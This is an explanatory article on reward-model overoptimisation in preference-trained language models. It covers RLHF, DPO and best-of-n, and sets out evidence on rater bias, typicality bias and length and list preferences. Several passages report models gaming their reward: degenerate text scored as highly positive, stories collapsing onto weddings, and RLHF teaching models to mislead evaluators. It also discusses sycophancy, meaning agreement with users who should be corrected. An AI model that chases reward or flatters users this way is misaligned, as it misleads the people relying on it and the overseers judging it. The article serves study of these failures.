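# Reward-model overoptimisation and predictable, pleasing responses in preference-trained language models

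## How preference training works and where it can go wrong

Preference training is the stage in building a chat assistant at which a language model learns from judgements about which responses are better. By then the model has learned from a very large body of writing to continue text, and usually to imitate example answers as well. Imitation makes it fluent but gives it little guidance on which of two fluent answers a person would prefer. Developers therefore show raters two responses to the same prompt and ask them to pick one. A rater may be a paid annotator, a user, or another model used in place of a person. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the best-known form of the method, a second model, called the reward model, learns from these choices to score any response. Developers then train the assistant to produce responses that the reward model scores more highly.

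Scores and choices are proxies for whether the response helped, which is harder to measure. Training on them can favour familiar, agreeable or convincing answers over helpful ones, and it is often unclear which part of the process causes this.

*Mysteries of mode collapse*, by the pseudonymous writer janus (2022), describes an early accident with overoptimisation at OpenAI, as told by Paul Christiano, who worked there at the time. His team trained a GPT model too hard against a reward model for positive sentiment, and the GPT model ended up describing a wedding party whatever prompt the team tried. The story usually got there plausibly, but at least once the model broke off, inserted a section break and began an unrelated story about a wedding. This is an anecdote retold from memory, and the team had tried only prompts from a fiction dataset.

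There are two explanations for the weddings. Christiano blamed a weak sentiment predictor that was probably much more confident about weddings than about other happy events. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) quote his remark in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of such anecdotes, but think the human labellers had probably favoured wedding stories consistently. The reward model predicted its raters' preferences incorrectly under the first explanation and correctly under the second. Following one comparison through the whole process shows why this difference matters.

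### From a comparison to a score

Suppose a user asks whether cooked rice left on the counter overnight is safe to eat. Answer A is to throw it out, because bacteria that survive cooking can leave a toxin that reheating does not destroy. Answer B is that the rice is usually fine if the user reheats it until it steams. A rater picks A, and the dataset records only that choice, without a score or a reason. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) first asked labellers for scores from 1 to 10, but the scores drifted as the model's outputs changed. Their paper, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, is an early OpenAI study that set out most of the process described here.

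To get from choices to scores, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. Each answer has a hidden score r, and the chance that a rater prefers A depends only on the difference between the two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the difference is 1 and A wins 73% of the time. A wins 50% of the time when the difference is 0, 88% when it is 2, and 95% when it is 3. Scores of 12 and 11 would also give 73%, so a score is meaningful only relative to another score.

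The reward model is usually a copy of the language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number. Training adjusts it to maximise the probability that the formula assigns to the raters' actual choices. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, each vote for A adds a penalty of 0.31 (minus the natural logarithm of 0.73) and each vote for B adds 1.31, so repeated votes for B would bring the scores closer together and eventually reverse their order. If 73 out of 100 raters pick A, the best fit is a difference of almost exactly 1.

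Preference training treats the other 27 as noise around a shared scale, though they may be people with different needs. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) argues for this reason that a single reward model is fundamentally unsuited to representing many different people.

### From a score to a policy

Researchers call the language model in training the policy: for each prompt, it assigns a probability to every possible response. It starts as a copy of a fixed reference model, normally the assistant as it stood before preference training. Training then tries to maximise

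average reward − β × KL divergence

The average reward is the mean score of the policy's own responses. The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model. It is the average, over the policy's responses, of the natural logarithm of each response's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference model. It is measured in nats and is zero when the policy is unchanged from the reference model. The coefficient β is the amount subtracted from the average reward for each nat of divergence, so a smaller β means stronger optimisation.

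Suppose the reference model has only two replies to the rice question, and gives A 40% of the time and B 60%. A policy that gives A 83% of the time has a KL divergence of 0.39 nats from the reference model, and one that always gives A has a divergence of 0.92 nats.

Ziegler and colleagues used the penalty to preserve some variety and to keep the policy producing the kinds of text on which the reward model's scores are meaningful. In their story-continuation tasks, they also relied on it to keep the text coherent and on topic, because the labellers judged only style. When they trained a policy against a sentiment classifier without the penalty, it produced strings such as "These These These sound flowed instantly easily", which the classifier rated 99.97% positive.

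The policy that maximises this objective has an exact formula:

π(y) = ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Here π(y) is the optimal policy's probability for response y, ref(y) is the reference model's, and Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. The optimal policy keeps the reference model's probabilities and multiplies each by a factor that grows exponentially with reward. For the rice question, with A scoring one point more than B, this gives:

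| β | Factor by which reward favours A over B | Share of A in the optimal policy |
|---|---|---|
| before training | 1 | 40% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 64% |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 83% |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 99.99% |

When two responses earn the same reward, the optimal policy keeps their relative probabilities from the reference model, so a more familiar phrasing stays more likely even if no rater favoured it. When rewards differ, a small β greatly magnifies the difference. Raters preferred A to B by 73 to 27, but the optimal policy at β = 0.1 almost never produces B. Ziegler and colleagues used β values of 0.1 and 0.03 for their summarisation tasks, with rewards scaled to a variance of one. Real training may not reach the optimal policy. On a sentiment task where they could estimate the optimum, their policies fell well below it after a run of normal length, though longer training closed most of the gap.

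Best-of-n uses the reward model without changing the policy. The system draws n responses, scores each and keeps the one with the highest score. In the rice example, four draws from the reference model have an 87% chance of including A, and the system will then select A if the reward model scores it highest. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the resulting distance between the output and the reference model as ln n − (n − 1)/n nats, which is about 1.8 for 16 draws and 5.9 for 1,000. The distance grows slowly with n, but the procedure still selects the response with the highest score, whether or not the response deserves it.

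Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs no separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) rearranges the formula for the optimal policy to express the reward in terms of the policy. The implied score of a response is β times the logarithm of π(y)/ref(y), plus a term that is the same for both answers and cancels in any comparison. The 83% policy in the table, at β = 0.5, implies a score difference of 1 and hence the original 73% preference for A. DPO can therefore fit the policy directly to the comparisons. It raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, with most weight on pairs whose implied scores are in the wrong order. This avoids reinforcement learning, but the policy still contains an implicit reward, which reflects any mistakes in the comparisons.

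### Predictable, pleasing and helpful

Here, an answer is pleasing if raters prefer it, helpful if it leaves the user better off, and predictable if a model trained on ordinary text finds it probable. Researchers usually measure predictability, or typicality, as the average log-probability per token (a word or piece of a word). The three properties often occur together. For example, "1,000" is a predictable, pleasing and helpful answer to a user who asks how many grams are in a kilogram.

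A predictable response may not please the person who requested it. A birthday verse that rhymes "day" with "way" will please plenty of people, but it does little for someone who asked for a verse unlike the ones in shops. Whether raters favour wording because it is familiar, a tendency known as typicality bias, is an empirical question.

Pleasing responses need not be typical of ordinary text. From GPT-5.1 onwards, OpenAI's models began using goblins and gremlins in their metaphors, which is rare in ordinary prose. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) traced the habit to a reward meant to encourage a playful "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, that reward tended to score responses with the creature words higher than responses to the same problem without them. The habit then spread to conversations in which nobody had selected the personality. Goblin metaphors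 were by then fairly predictable from these models but still unusual in ordinary text, so whether a response counts as predictable depends on what it is compared with. Researchers use the term "mode collapse" when a model's outputs concentrate on a few responses where many would do, whether or not those responses are typical elsewhere.

Helpful answers can also fail to please. In one experiment in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), a model was rewarded only if its answer to a question was correct or its program passed every test. Correctness went up, while human approval rose slightly or even fell. The question-answering reward did not encourage persuasive explanations, and evaluators often said they were unsure. Answer B in the rice example has the opposite problem, because it would please anyone who hopes to eat the rice but is wrong. Sycophancy, which means agreeing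 with or praising users when they should be corrected, is the same kind of error.

### Reward-model error and rater error

Let h stand for how much an answer helps, v for the score that would reproduce the raters' preferences exactly, and r for the score that the reward model gives. The gap between reward and help then has two parts:

r − h = (r − v) + (v − h)

The term r − v is reward-model error, the difference between what the reward model scores highly and what raters would prefer. The term v − h is rater error, the difference between what raters prefer and what actually helps. Collecting more comparisons from the same raters, or using a larger reward model, can shrink reward-model error but does not change rater error. If the raters had split 73 to 27 in favour of B, a perfect reward model would have learned that preference, and at β = 0.1 the optimal policy would recommend eating the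 rice more than 99.99% of the time.

Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) prove a more exact version of this in *BA-DPO*. In their model, each rater judges by the true reward plus a personal bias towards some attribute of the response. If enough raters judge the same pairs, the comparisons reveal how the biases differ between raters, but not the part that all raters share, because raters who all overvalue an attribute make the same choices as they would if it really were worth that much. More data of the same kind does not help, so somebody has to decide on other grounds how much of the attribute the policy's responses should have.

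In their experiment, they ended each response with a signature whose first name signalled a gender and a race. They simulated sixty annotators with an average bias of about 1 on the score scale, enough to raise the chance of preferring the response with the favoured kind of name from 50% to roughly 73% when two responses were otherwise equal. After DPO, a policy that had previously used each kind of name equally often used the favoured kind with probability 0.96. Because the annotators were simulated, the experiment demonstrates the mechanism but doesn't show how large the shared biases of real people are.

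Cases with human raters are harder to interpret because nobody has direct access to h. Ziegler and colleagues trained a summariser on 60,000 comparisons and found that it mostly copied whole sentences from the source. Labellers preferred its output to human-written reference summaries 96% of the time on Reddit posts and 84% on news articles. The researchers concluded that the labellers had not been judging quality as intended, perhaps because copying is quick to check. Rater error is a plausible explanation, but the labellers also had good reasons to prefer the copied summaries. Some of the human references were poor (one reads, in full, "Emma music gud yes very love magic"), and the copied summaries were accurate in 26 of 30 Reddit cases and 29 of 30 news cases.

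Much of the experimental evidence comes from studies that don't use human raters. Gao and colleagues replaced the raters with a large "gold" reward model. They trained smaller reward models on its labels, then optimised a policy against the smaller models' scores (the proxy reward). Treating the gold reward as the truth let them measure overoptimisation, in which the proxy reward keeps climbing while the gold reward stalls or falls. But because the gold reward is correct by definition, such an experiment measures reward-model error and can't show whether raters want the right things.

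### The rater, the reward model and the optimiser

The trouble could start with the rater, the reward model or the optimiser, which is the procedure that pushes the policy towards high scores. Lambert's *Lecture 9* takes a familiar list of causes from a 2023 talk by John Schulman. The list includes a reward model that cannot represent the preferences exactly, a reward model that overfits its training comparisons, and a policy that trains too hard against the reward model. None of these is a fault in the preferences themselves. Lambert also describes reward-model accuracy as "a proxy for a proxy", which leaves room for the rater as a source of error.

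Raters may consistently prefer responses that are not the most helpful, or they may use shortcuts, as the summarisation labellers seem to have done. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes that raters' working conditions also shift their choices systematically, and that the reward model learns this shift. This is still a hypothesis, though there is a plan to test it.

*The Alignment Ceiling* (Lambert and Calandra, 2023) reported that reward models often agreed with only 60–75% of held-out comparisons. Much of the remaining 25–40% may reflect disagreement among raters rather than reward-model error. Where raters split 73 to 27, even a flawless reward model can match at most 73% of individual votes. Ziegler and colleagues found that two raters choosing the best of four texts picked the same one 38% of the time for sentiment and 46% for Reddit summaries, compared with 25%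 expected by chance.

An optimiser can do damage just by exploiting errors already in the reward model. A reward model that badly overrates one response in a million is harmless until something searches through a million responses or trains a policy to produce that one. Overoptimisation also differs from ordinary overfitting because, as Lambert points out, the policy does get better at earning reward, even on new prompts, but the reward no longer tracks the goal.

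We cannot tell from the finished assistant which of these happened. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) makes this point about the reward model and the optimiser, and it also applies to the rater. The weddings would look the same under either explanation. A simple test would have been to show new raters a wedding and another happy ending to the same story and ask which was more positive. A strong preference for the wedding would have supported Dharna and colleagues, and no clear preference would have supported Christiano, but as far as Christiano knew, OpenAI did not look into it further. Raters may not even have been involved, since janus does not specify how the reward model was trained, and Ziegler and colleagues built sentiment rewards both from human comparisons and from Amazon reviews. In either case, a good story has to be more than "as positive as possible". The KL penalty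 had to preserve the other qualities, and it fails to do so once the policy has moved far enough from the reference model.

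## Do raters prefer familiar wording?

The labellers behind the wedding stories may have favoured one particular subject. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025; published at ICML 2026) proposes a far more general preference, typicality bias, in which raters tend to choose the more conventional of two equally good answers, whatever the subject. Even a reward model that predicted raters' choices perfectly would learn this bias, and training could then narrow what the assistant writes.

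Raters may prefer a plain sentence because it is easier to understand, which helps the user, so a preference for familiar wording is not always an error. Zhang and colleagues define the bias as the preference that remains when two answers are equally good. The main difficulty is finding such pairs.

### Familiarity in psychology experiments

The hypothesis rests on several findings about people's liking for the familiar. The best known is the mere-exposure effect, which *Attitudinal Effects of Mere Exposure* (Zajonc, 1968) demonstrated with words that meant nothing to the subjects. Zajonc told 72 people they would be learning to pronounce foreign words and showed them "Turkish" ones such as "afworbu" and "nansoma", some once and others up to 25 times. Each time, they saw a word for about two seconds and said it aloud. He then told them the words were adjectives and asked them to guess, on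 a seven-point scale, whether each meant something good or bad.

Zajonc varied which words each person saw most often, so he could compare ratings of the same word after many exposures and after few. All twelve words got better ratings from people who had seen them at least five times than from people who had seen them at most twice. To check whether people just liked words they had learned to pronounce, he repeated the experiment with Chinese-like characters that they only looked at. The result was the same for all but one character. Ratings rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of exposures, so going from one exposure to five raised ratings about as much as going from five to twenty-five.

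Raters reading chatbot answers, by contrast, already know nearly all the words. Zajonc discusses an experiment by Amster and Glasman in which extra exposure to ordinary English words made no difference. He did not find this surprising, because ten more repetitions add only 1% to the exposure of someone who has already met a word a thousand times. Lifetime exposure differs much more between common and rare words, but for that comparison he had only correlations. He asked 100 students to pick the more favourable word in each of 154 pairs of opposites, and in 126 pairs the word that most of them picked was also the more common one in print. Cause and effect could run either way. As he says of a similar correlation, people may like roses because they see so many, or there may be many roses because people like them. Later research has found that liking often rises with repetition up to a point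 and then falls.

A common explanation of the effect is processing fluency, or how easily people take something in. Seeing a thing again makes it easier to process, and people mistake that ease for liking. Zhang and colleagues cite work on fluency for the broader claim that people automatically judge easily processed content to be truer and better. They also cite schema congruity theory, which concerns how well new information fits a person's existing mental models. They read it as predicting that people accept information less critically when it fits well. Research in that tradition has also found that people can prefer things that depart mildly from what they expect, so the theory supports the hypothesis less than the other two ideas do.

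Answer B in the rice example shows how these tendencies could mislead a rater. "Usually fine if you reheat it" is easy to read and fits what many people already do with leftovers. But none of this psychology research measures whether raters prefer predictable answers, and predictability is different from how often people have seen the words. For example, "photosynthesis" is rare in ordinary text but highly predictable in an answer about how plants make sugar.

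### The bias as a formula

Zhang and colleagues measure typicality with a base model, which is a language model trained only to continue ordinary text. Writing h(y) for how much answer y helps, as before, their formula for its reward is

r(y) = h(y) + α × log ref(y) + ε

Here ref(y) is the probability the base model assigns to the answer given the prompt. The weight α sets how much typicality affects the reward apart from helpfulness. If α is positive, the more probable of two equally helpful answers gets the higher reward. The noise term ε depends only on the prompt, so it cancels out in a comparison of two answers to the same prompt.

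Under the Bradley-Terry model, the natural logarithm of the odds that a rater prefers A to B is then

h(A) − h(B) + α × (log ref(A) − log ref(B))

When A and B are equally helpful, the first two terms cancel and only the typicality term is left. Estimating α therefore requires pairs of answers known to be equally helpful, or a good enough measure of h to correct for differences in helpfulness.

### The HelpSteer measurement

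Zhang and colleagues looked for such pairs in HelpSteer, an NVIDIA dataset (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023). About 200 raters in the United States scored 37,120 answers from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. A single model with 43 billion parameters wrote the answers, four to a prompt. The raters scored each answer on its own, so Zhang and colleagues built the comparisons afterwards by pairing answers to the same prompt and counting the one with the higher helpfulness score as the winner.

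They used the correctness score as a proxy for h and kept the 6,874 pairs in which both answers had the same score. For each answer they computed the average log-probability per token under two base models, Llama 3.1 405B and GLM 4.5. They then fitted the formula to see how well the difference in typicality predicted the winner. α was 0.57 with Llama and 0.65 with GLM, with a standard error of 0.07 in both cases, so chance is a very unlikely explanation (p < 10⁻¹⁴).

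The odds ratio shows the size of the effect more clearly. Suppose each of two answers would otherwise have a 50% chance of winning, or odds of 1 to 1. If one is more typical by one standard deviation of the differences in the data, its odds rise to 1.42 to 1 on the Llama estimate, which is a 58.7% chance of winning (1.42 divided by 2.42). The GLM odds ratio of 1.47 gives 59.5%.

Zhang and colleagues also give the effect as 17–19 percentage points, but that figure spans two standard deviations, from an answer one standard deviation less typical than its rival to an answer one standard deviation more typical. On these estimates, the less typical answer still wins about four times in ten, although The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that raters "almost always" picked the answers that the base models ranked as most likely.

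Even that result covers only pairs in which raters scored one answer as more helpful than the other. Zhang and colleagues seem to have left out ties, which give the regression no preferred answer to predict. Four answers to each of roughly 9,000 prompts would make more than 50,000 pairs, but their full set contains 28,283. If ties were included, the effect of typicality across equally correct answers would be smaller.

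They ran a second regression on the full set, adding the difference in correctness as a predictor. The last two columns below are derived from their published figures.

| Pairs | Base model | α | Odds ratio per standard deviation | Chance that the more typical answer wins | Implied standard deviation (nats per token) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6,874 with equal correctness | Llama 3.1 405B | 0.57 | 1.42 | 58.7% | 0.62 |
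| 6,874 with equal correctness | GLM 4.5 | 0.65 | 1.47 | 59.5% | 0.59 |
| All 28,283 | Llama 3.1 405B | 0.46 | 1.80 | 64.3% | 1.29 |
| All 28,283 | GLM 4.5 | 0.49 | 1.83 | 64.7% | 1.24 |

The full set has a smaller α but a larger odds ratio because its differences in typicality are about twice as spread out. α is the effect of one nat per token, while the odds ratio is the effect of one standard deviation and equals e^(α × standard deviation), so the larger standard deviation more than offsets the smaller α. The spread is presumably wider because answers that differ in correctness also differ more in other ways.

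The estimated α can't be used directly in the formula, or in any calculation of how far the bias narrows a trained model, because the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer and the test used the average per token. If two 100-token answers differ by 0.6 nats per token, they differ by 60 nats in total. Multiplying 60 by the estimated α of 0.57 would make the more typical answer practically certain to win, but its chance estimated from the data is under 60%.

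### Other reasons for a typical answer to win

Two answers with the same correctness score may still differ in correctness. The five-point scale is coarse, and *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), which describes the successor dataset, reports that HelpSteer had only one rater per answer. When NVIDIA began collecting the successor dataset, with guidelines derived from the original ones, agreement between raters on correctness was only 0.47, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If the HelpSteer scores were about as noisy, many "equally correct" pairs contained one answer that was better. Base models encode a good deal of knowledge about the world, so they would often assign the better answer a higher probability, and α would capture part of the difference in quality.

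Coherence is a more serious problem. In HelpSteer, coherence means consistency and clarity of expression, and its correlation with helpfulness is 0.63. Wang and colleagues, who created the dataset, used perplexity under a base model to measure the coherence of their own model's answers automatically. On a standard test with shuffled text, this measure was right in 98.5% of cases for Reddit posts and 99.7% for legal documents. Perplexity is another form of the average log-probability per token, which Zhang and colleagues use to measure typicality. A rater who marks down muddled answers will therefore appear to have a typicality bias, even if that rater doesn't care about familiarity itself.

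The probability that the base model assigns to an answer also depends on the prompt, so an answer that ignores the question will usually look untypical. Many HelpSteer prompts supply a document and ask for a summary, an extract or an answer based on it. Answers that stay close to the document's wording are then highly predictable. Much of the typicality measured in HelpSteer may therefore reflect faithfulness to a source, as in the copied summaries that Ziegler and colleagues' labellers preferred, rather than the rater's familiarity with the wording.

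Length could also explain part of the effect. Later words in an answer tend to be easier to predict because more text precedes them, so the words in longer answers may be more predictable on average, and raters may like the extra detail. But the correlation between length and helpfulness in HelpSteer is only 0.20. By a rough calculation, length would have to track typicality almost perfectly to explain the whole effect. Coherence is much more strongly related to helpfulness, so it would need only a weak correlation with typicality to do so.

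The estimates may also be too low. If fluent text seems truer than it is, as Zhang and colleagues argue, then raters will also have given it higher correctness scores. Choosing pairs with equal correctness scores would then remove some of the bias that the test was meant to detect, since an answer that seemed correct only because it read smoothly would be matched with one that was correct.

Raters who scored these answers tended to find the more typical one more helpful, and the tendency is too strong to be chance. It is much less clear how much of it reflects a preference for familiar wording. Zhang and colleagues controlled only for correctness, though HelpSteer also has scores for coherence and verbosity that would have been easy to add to the regression. Wang and colleagues found that correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity each contributed significantly to helpfulness and together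 accounted for 73% of its variance.

### Four more datasets

Zhang and colleagues also took 2,500 pairs from each of four other preference datasets and counted how often five smaller base models, with between 4 billion and 70 billion parameters, assigned the preferred answer a higher probability.

| Dataset | Source of the judgements | Pairs in which the preferred answer was more probable |
|---|---|---|
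| OpenAI TL;DR (summaries) | People | 51.6–56.4% |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 57.5–60.2% |
| HelpSteer2 | People | 56.2–60.8% |
| Skywork Preference | Mixed | 58.8–61.7% |

All twenty figures are above 50%. Zhang and colleagues describe them as 4–12 points above chance, but the two lowest, both from the TL;DR summaries, are 51.6% and 52.4%. With 2,500 pairs, the margin of error is about two points either way, so 51.6% is compatible with no preference.

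UltraFeedback needs separate treatment because GPT-4 supplied its labels. Mere exposure and fluency are theories about people, but the pattern is at least as strong in GPT-4's judgements as in the human judgements of the TL;DR summaries. GPT-4 may have learned the human preference in training, may favour probable text independently of it, or may have recognised better answers. The dataset therefore can't show that human raters have a typicality bias, but it does show that replacing them with a model doesn't necessarily remove the pattern.

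These counts have a more basic weakness than the HelpSteer regression because they do not adjust for quality. In HelpSteer2, the correlation between correctness and helpfulness is 0.94. If raters usually prefer the more correct answer, and base models assign somewhat higher probability to correct answers, the HelpSteer2 figures would exceed 50% even if raters had no preference for familiar wording. Length is an unlikely explanation in this dataset, since its correlation with helpfulness is only 0.08.

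The version of *Verbalized Sampling* submitted for conference review reports the same twenty figures but interprets them differently. It treats them as the rates at which base models agree with the raters, and concludes that the models already lean towards human preferences before any preference training. The figures fit both interpretations because they measure how often models and raters agree, but not why. Raters may prefer probable answers, or models trained on human writing may have learned to assign high probability to good answers.

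As of December 2026, there seems to be no independent replication of the HelpSteer result, successful or failed. Later papers mostly take the result as given. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026), for example, presents typicality bias as a root cause of mode collapse. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) summarises the finding more exactly, as a tendency to favour more probable answers even when the alternatives are equally correct. It adds that larger preference datasets would not remove this tendency, which follows if the tendency is rater error. Both papers cite the measurement without repeating it.

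An experiment could separate familiarity from quality by changing only the wording. Two versions of the advice to throw out the rice could give the same facts in the same order and at the same length, one in stock phrases and the other in less common but equally clear ones. Some raters would choose between them, and others would check that the two were equally easy to understand. If raters clearly preferred the stock phrasing across many such pairs, that would be typicality bias in Zhang and colleagues' sense. A result near 50% would suggest that much of the HelpSteer effect comes from coherence and other kinds of quality that the correctness score misses.

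### When very probable text gets worse ratings

An earlier experiment appears to contradict the idea that raters favour probable text. In *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*, Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020; a different Zhang) asked 146 crowdworkers to rate 100 passages written by the language model GPT-2, chosen to cover a wide range of probabilities under that model. Ratings rose with log-probability up to −58.09, then fell. The researchers call this the likelihood trap.

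In one of their examples, the prompt was the opening of a news item about the Atlanta Falcons. A sensible continuation had a log-probability of −74, while a far more probable one, at −14, mostly repeated the opening. For another prompt, a continuation at −229 was a string of garbled names and letters. Raters disliked both the gibberish and the repetition, and the best passages had probabilities in between.

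The two results are compatible because they mostly concern different parts of the probability range. Fewer than 0.5% of GPT-2's ordinary samples were more probable than the turning point, so among passages the model would normally produce, the more probable ones tended to get better ratings. HelpSteer's answers were also ordinary samples, from a larger model, and probably few of them were pure repetition. The regression also fits a single slope to all the pairs, so α would be positive even if the preference weakened or reversed among the most predictable answers, as long as there were few of them. The −58.09 figure does not carry over to a chat assistant, because it depends on the model and on the length of the passages.

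*On the probability-quality paradox in language generation* (Meister, Wiher and colleagues, 2022) offers a reason for the turning point. The paper measures the information in a text by its negative log-probability, so less probable text carries more information. Its hypothesis is that good text carries about as much information as human language does on average, and that readers dislike text with much more or much less. A biased coin shows how the most probable outcome can be atypical. If a coin lands heads 90% of the time, the single most probable sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, but an ordinary run includes about ten tails, and a run without any would look suspicious. Quality ratings of human and machine text across several tasks gave the hypothesis preliminary support.

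On this view, people's liking for predictable text has a limit, as does their liking for a repeated word or picture. The typicality term in Zhang and colleagues' formula, however, rises with probability without limit. The formula can still account for the likelihood trap, because a passage that repeats its prompt is useless, and the fall in h can outweigh the gain from typicality. But gibberish is also useless, and it is improbable, and Hugh Zhang and colleagues did not match their passages for quality. If differences in quality explain why ratings fall among the most probable passages, they may also explain much of the rise at lower probabilities.

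## What reward models learn from the comparisons

A reward model learns from raters' choices without their reasons, so it rewards any feature that helps predict those choices, whether raters liked the feature itself or something that usually came with it. Familiar wording, coherence and correctness tend to occur in the same answers, which made them hard to separate in the HelpSteer regression, and fitting a reward model to such data doesn't separate them either.

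### How length earns a reward of its own

Suppose raters compare 1,000 pairs of answers to food-safety questions. In each pair, only one answer gives a reason for its advice. Raters pick that answer 80% of the time, whatever its length. But giving a reason takes words, so the answer with the reason is also the longer one in 80% of pairs. The longer answer then wins 680 comparisons. It has the reason in 640 of them and lacks it in the other 40.

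A reward model that could measure only length would fit these choices best by giving the longer answer an extra 0.75 points, the natural logarithm of 680/320. One that always recognised a reason would give 1.39 points for the reason and nothing for length, because length adds no information once the reason is known. Real reward models presumably fall in between. The table gives the best fit for different levels of skill at recognising reasons, and the chance that the reward model prefers a padded copy of an answer to the original.

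| Pairs in which the reward model correctly identifies the answer with the reason | Points for the reason | Points for length | Chance of preferring the padded copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 0 | 0.75 | 68% |
| 75% | 0.47 | 0.65 | 66% |
| 90% | 0.88 | 0.41 | 60% |
| 100% | 1.39 | 0 | 50% |

At 75%, length adds more to the score than the reason does, so the reward model favours the longer answer even when the shorter one seems to contain the reason. These raters would split evenly between an answer and its padded copy, so the points the reward model gives for length are an error. More comparisons of the same kind would not remove those points, because they are already the best fit for a reward model with that level of skill. Optimisation magnifies the error. At β = 0.1, a bonus of 0.65 points multiplies the odds of the padded copy by more than 600.

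*Selective Tie Learning* (2026) summarises earlier work that traces this kind of reliance to two properties of the data. A feature may be more common among preferred answers overall, or it may correlate with real quality, as length does here. Researchers cannot tell from either property what raters wanted, since raters who liked long answers for their length could also have produced the 680 wins. To find out, researchers have to show people pairs that differ only in the feature.

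### Changing one feature at a time

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, ran this test on length, list structure, jargon, vagueness and flattery. For each feature, they took 100 questions and had GPT-4o rewrite an answer to exaggerate the feature, then rewrite that version to remove it. Both versions had been rewritten, so the side effects of rewriting should roughly cancel. Four open reward models, all trained on a preference collection called Skywork, scored the pairs, and three people judged each pair.

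| Exaggerated feature | How often reward models preferred it | How often people preferred it | What the gap suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% | Reward-model error |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% | Reward-model error |
| Vagueness | About 61% | Much less often | Reward-model error, on weaker evidence |
| List structure | 89.5% | About as often | Rater error, if the lists did not help |
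| Flattery | Slightly less often than people | About 50% | No excess in the reward models |

The human figures come from roughly 90 pairs per feature, which gives a margin of error of about ten points, but the gaps for length and jargon are more than twice that. The reward models chose the plainer answer slightly more than half the time, so they did not favour jargon, but they failed to learn how strongly people disliked it.

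The researchers judged vagueness themselves, because most of the questions were about language-processing research and needed expert knowledge. They agreed with one another more than the judges of any other feature did, but they knew what the study was testing for.

Bharadwaj and colleagues also report that the reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs on average. Some of this disagreement is noise in the human verdicts. The agreement rate they give for length implies that only about one verdict in six was unanimous, and no reward model could reliably predict the split votes. The difference in overall rates is better evidence, because random disagreement on individual pairs largely averages out.

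People disliked the long answers, but they may not dislike length in general. In one example, the rewrite changed "strengthens muscles" to "muscular fortification through resistance training", which added jargon as well as length. It also added facts, such as how long to exercise each day. The result shows that the reward models tolerated a kind of padding that people rejected, but it is weaker evidence that people prefer short answers.

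The reward models and the people did, however, agree about lists. If assistants use too many lists, this experiment gives no reason to attribute that to a mismatch between the reward model and its raters' preferences. The preference for lists may not even be an error, since a list can make an answer easier to use and nobody measured whether these lists did.

To find where the reward models' preferences came from, the researchers examined 2,500 of the Skywork training pairs. When only one of the two answers was a list, it was preferred 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, it was preferred 54.4% of the time. The researchers describe these as human choices, although Skywork mixes human and model judgements. The jargon figure fits the worked example fairly well. In ordinary data, technical terms often come with expertise, so a slight preference for jargon is compatible with a strong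 dislike of jargon that adds nothing. A reward model fitted to the data would not learn that dislike.

The explanation works less well for length and vagueness. The researchers found that the correlation between each of these features and winning was about the same in the training sample as in human judgements of the rewritten pairs, which mostly went against the longer answer. Long answers therefore don't seem to win more often in the sample, as they would need to for a reward model to learn the preference in this simple way. Reward models may have learned combinations of features that counting each one separately misses, or they may have had some of these leanings before preference training.

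### Adding a preference for lists on purpose

Tracing a preference back to existing data can only suggest its cause. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) instead added the suspected cause to the data. They started with pairs from UltraFeedback, the dataset with GPT-4's judgements, and deleted every example that contained a list or bold text. A reward model trained on the rest preferred lists in 51% of 200 test pairs that differed only in format, so it had almost no preference between the formats.

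They then added pairs that differed only in whether the answer used a list, and always labelled the answer with the list the winner. When these pairs made up 0.7% of the data, or about 500 pairs at most, the preference for lists rose to 77.5%. Most of the change took far fewer pairs, since 0.14% was enough to reach 71.5%, while 1.4% raised the preference only to 79.5%. The preference for bold text rose more slowly at first, from 57.5% to 61% and then 66%, before jumping to 88% when the added pairs made up 0.7% of the data.

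So few pairs can have so large an effect because only the format explains which answer won. In an ordinary comparison, the winner may be more accurate, clearer and longer, and training spreads the credit among these differences. In an added pair, a reward model that ignores the list format gives both answers the same score and incurs a penalty of 0.69 (minus the natural logarithm of one half). Training can lower that penalty only by raising the score of lists.

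No rater took part in this step, and the reward model learned exactly what the labels contained, so the experiment can't show whether raters or reward models are at fault in ordinary training. It does show that an average over a whole dataset can hide the cause. If lists were preferred more often in 500 pairs out of tens of thousands, the overall counts would hardly change. The same could be true of length in Skywork.

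Xuanchang Zhang and colleagues also tested existing models on pairs that differed only in format, and the preferences varied widely. One reward model chose the version with emojis in 15% of pairs, while a model trained to criticise answers chose it in 97%. Nearly all the models preferred bold text, but one trained with DPO on UltraFeedback, a dataset that favours bold text and similar formats only slightly, chose it in just 37.5% of pairs. GPT-4 Turbo, used as a judge, favoured every format tested, from 76% of the time for lists to 90% for bold.

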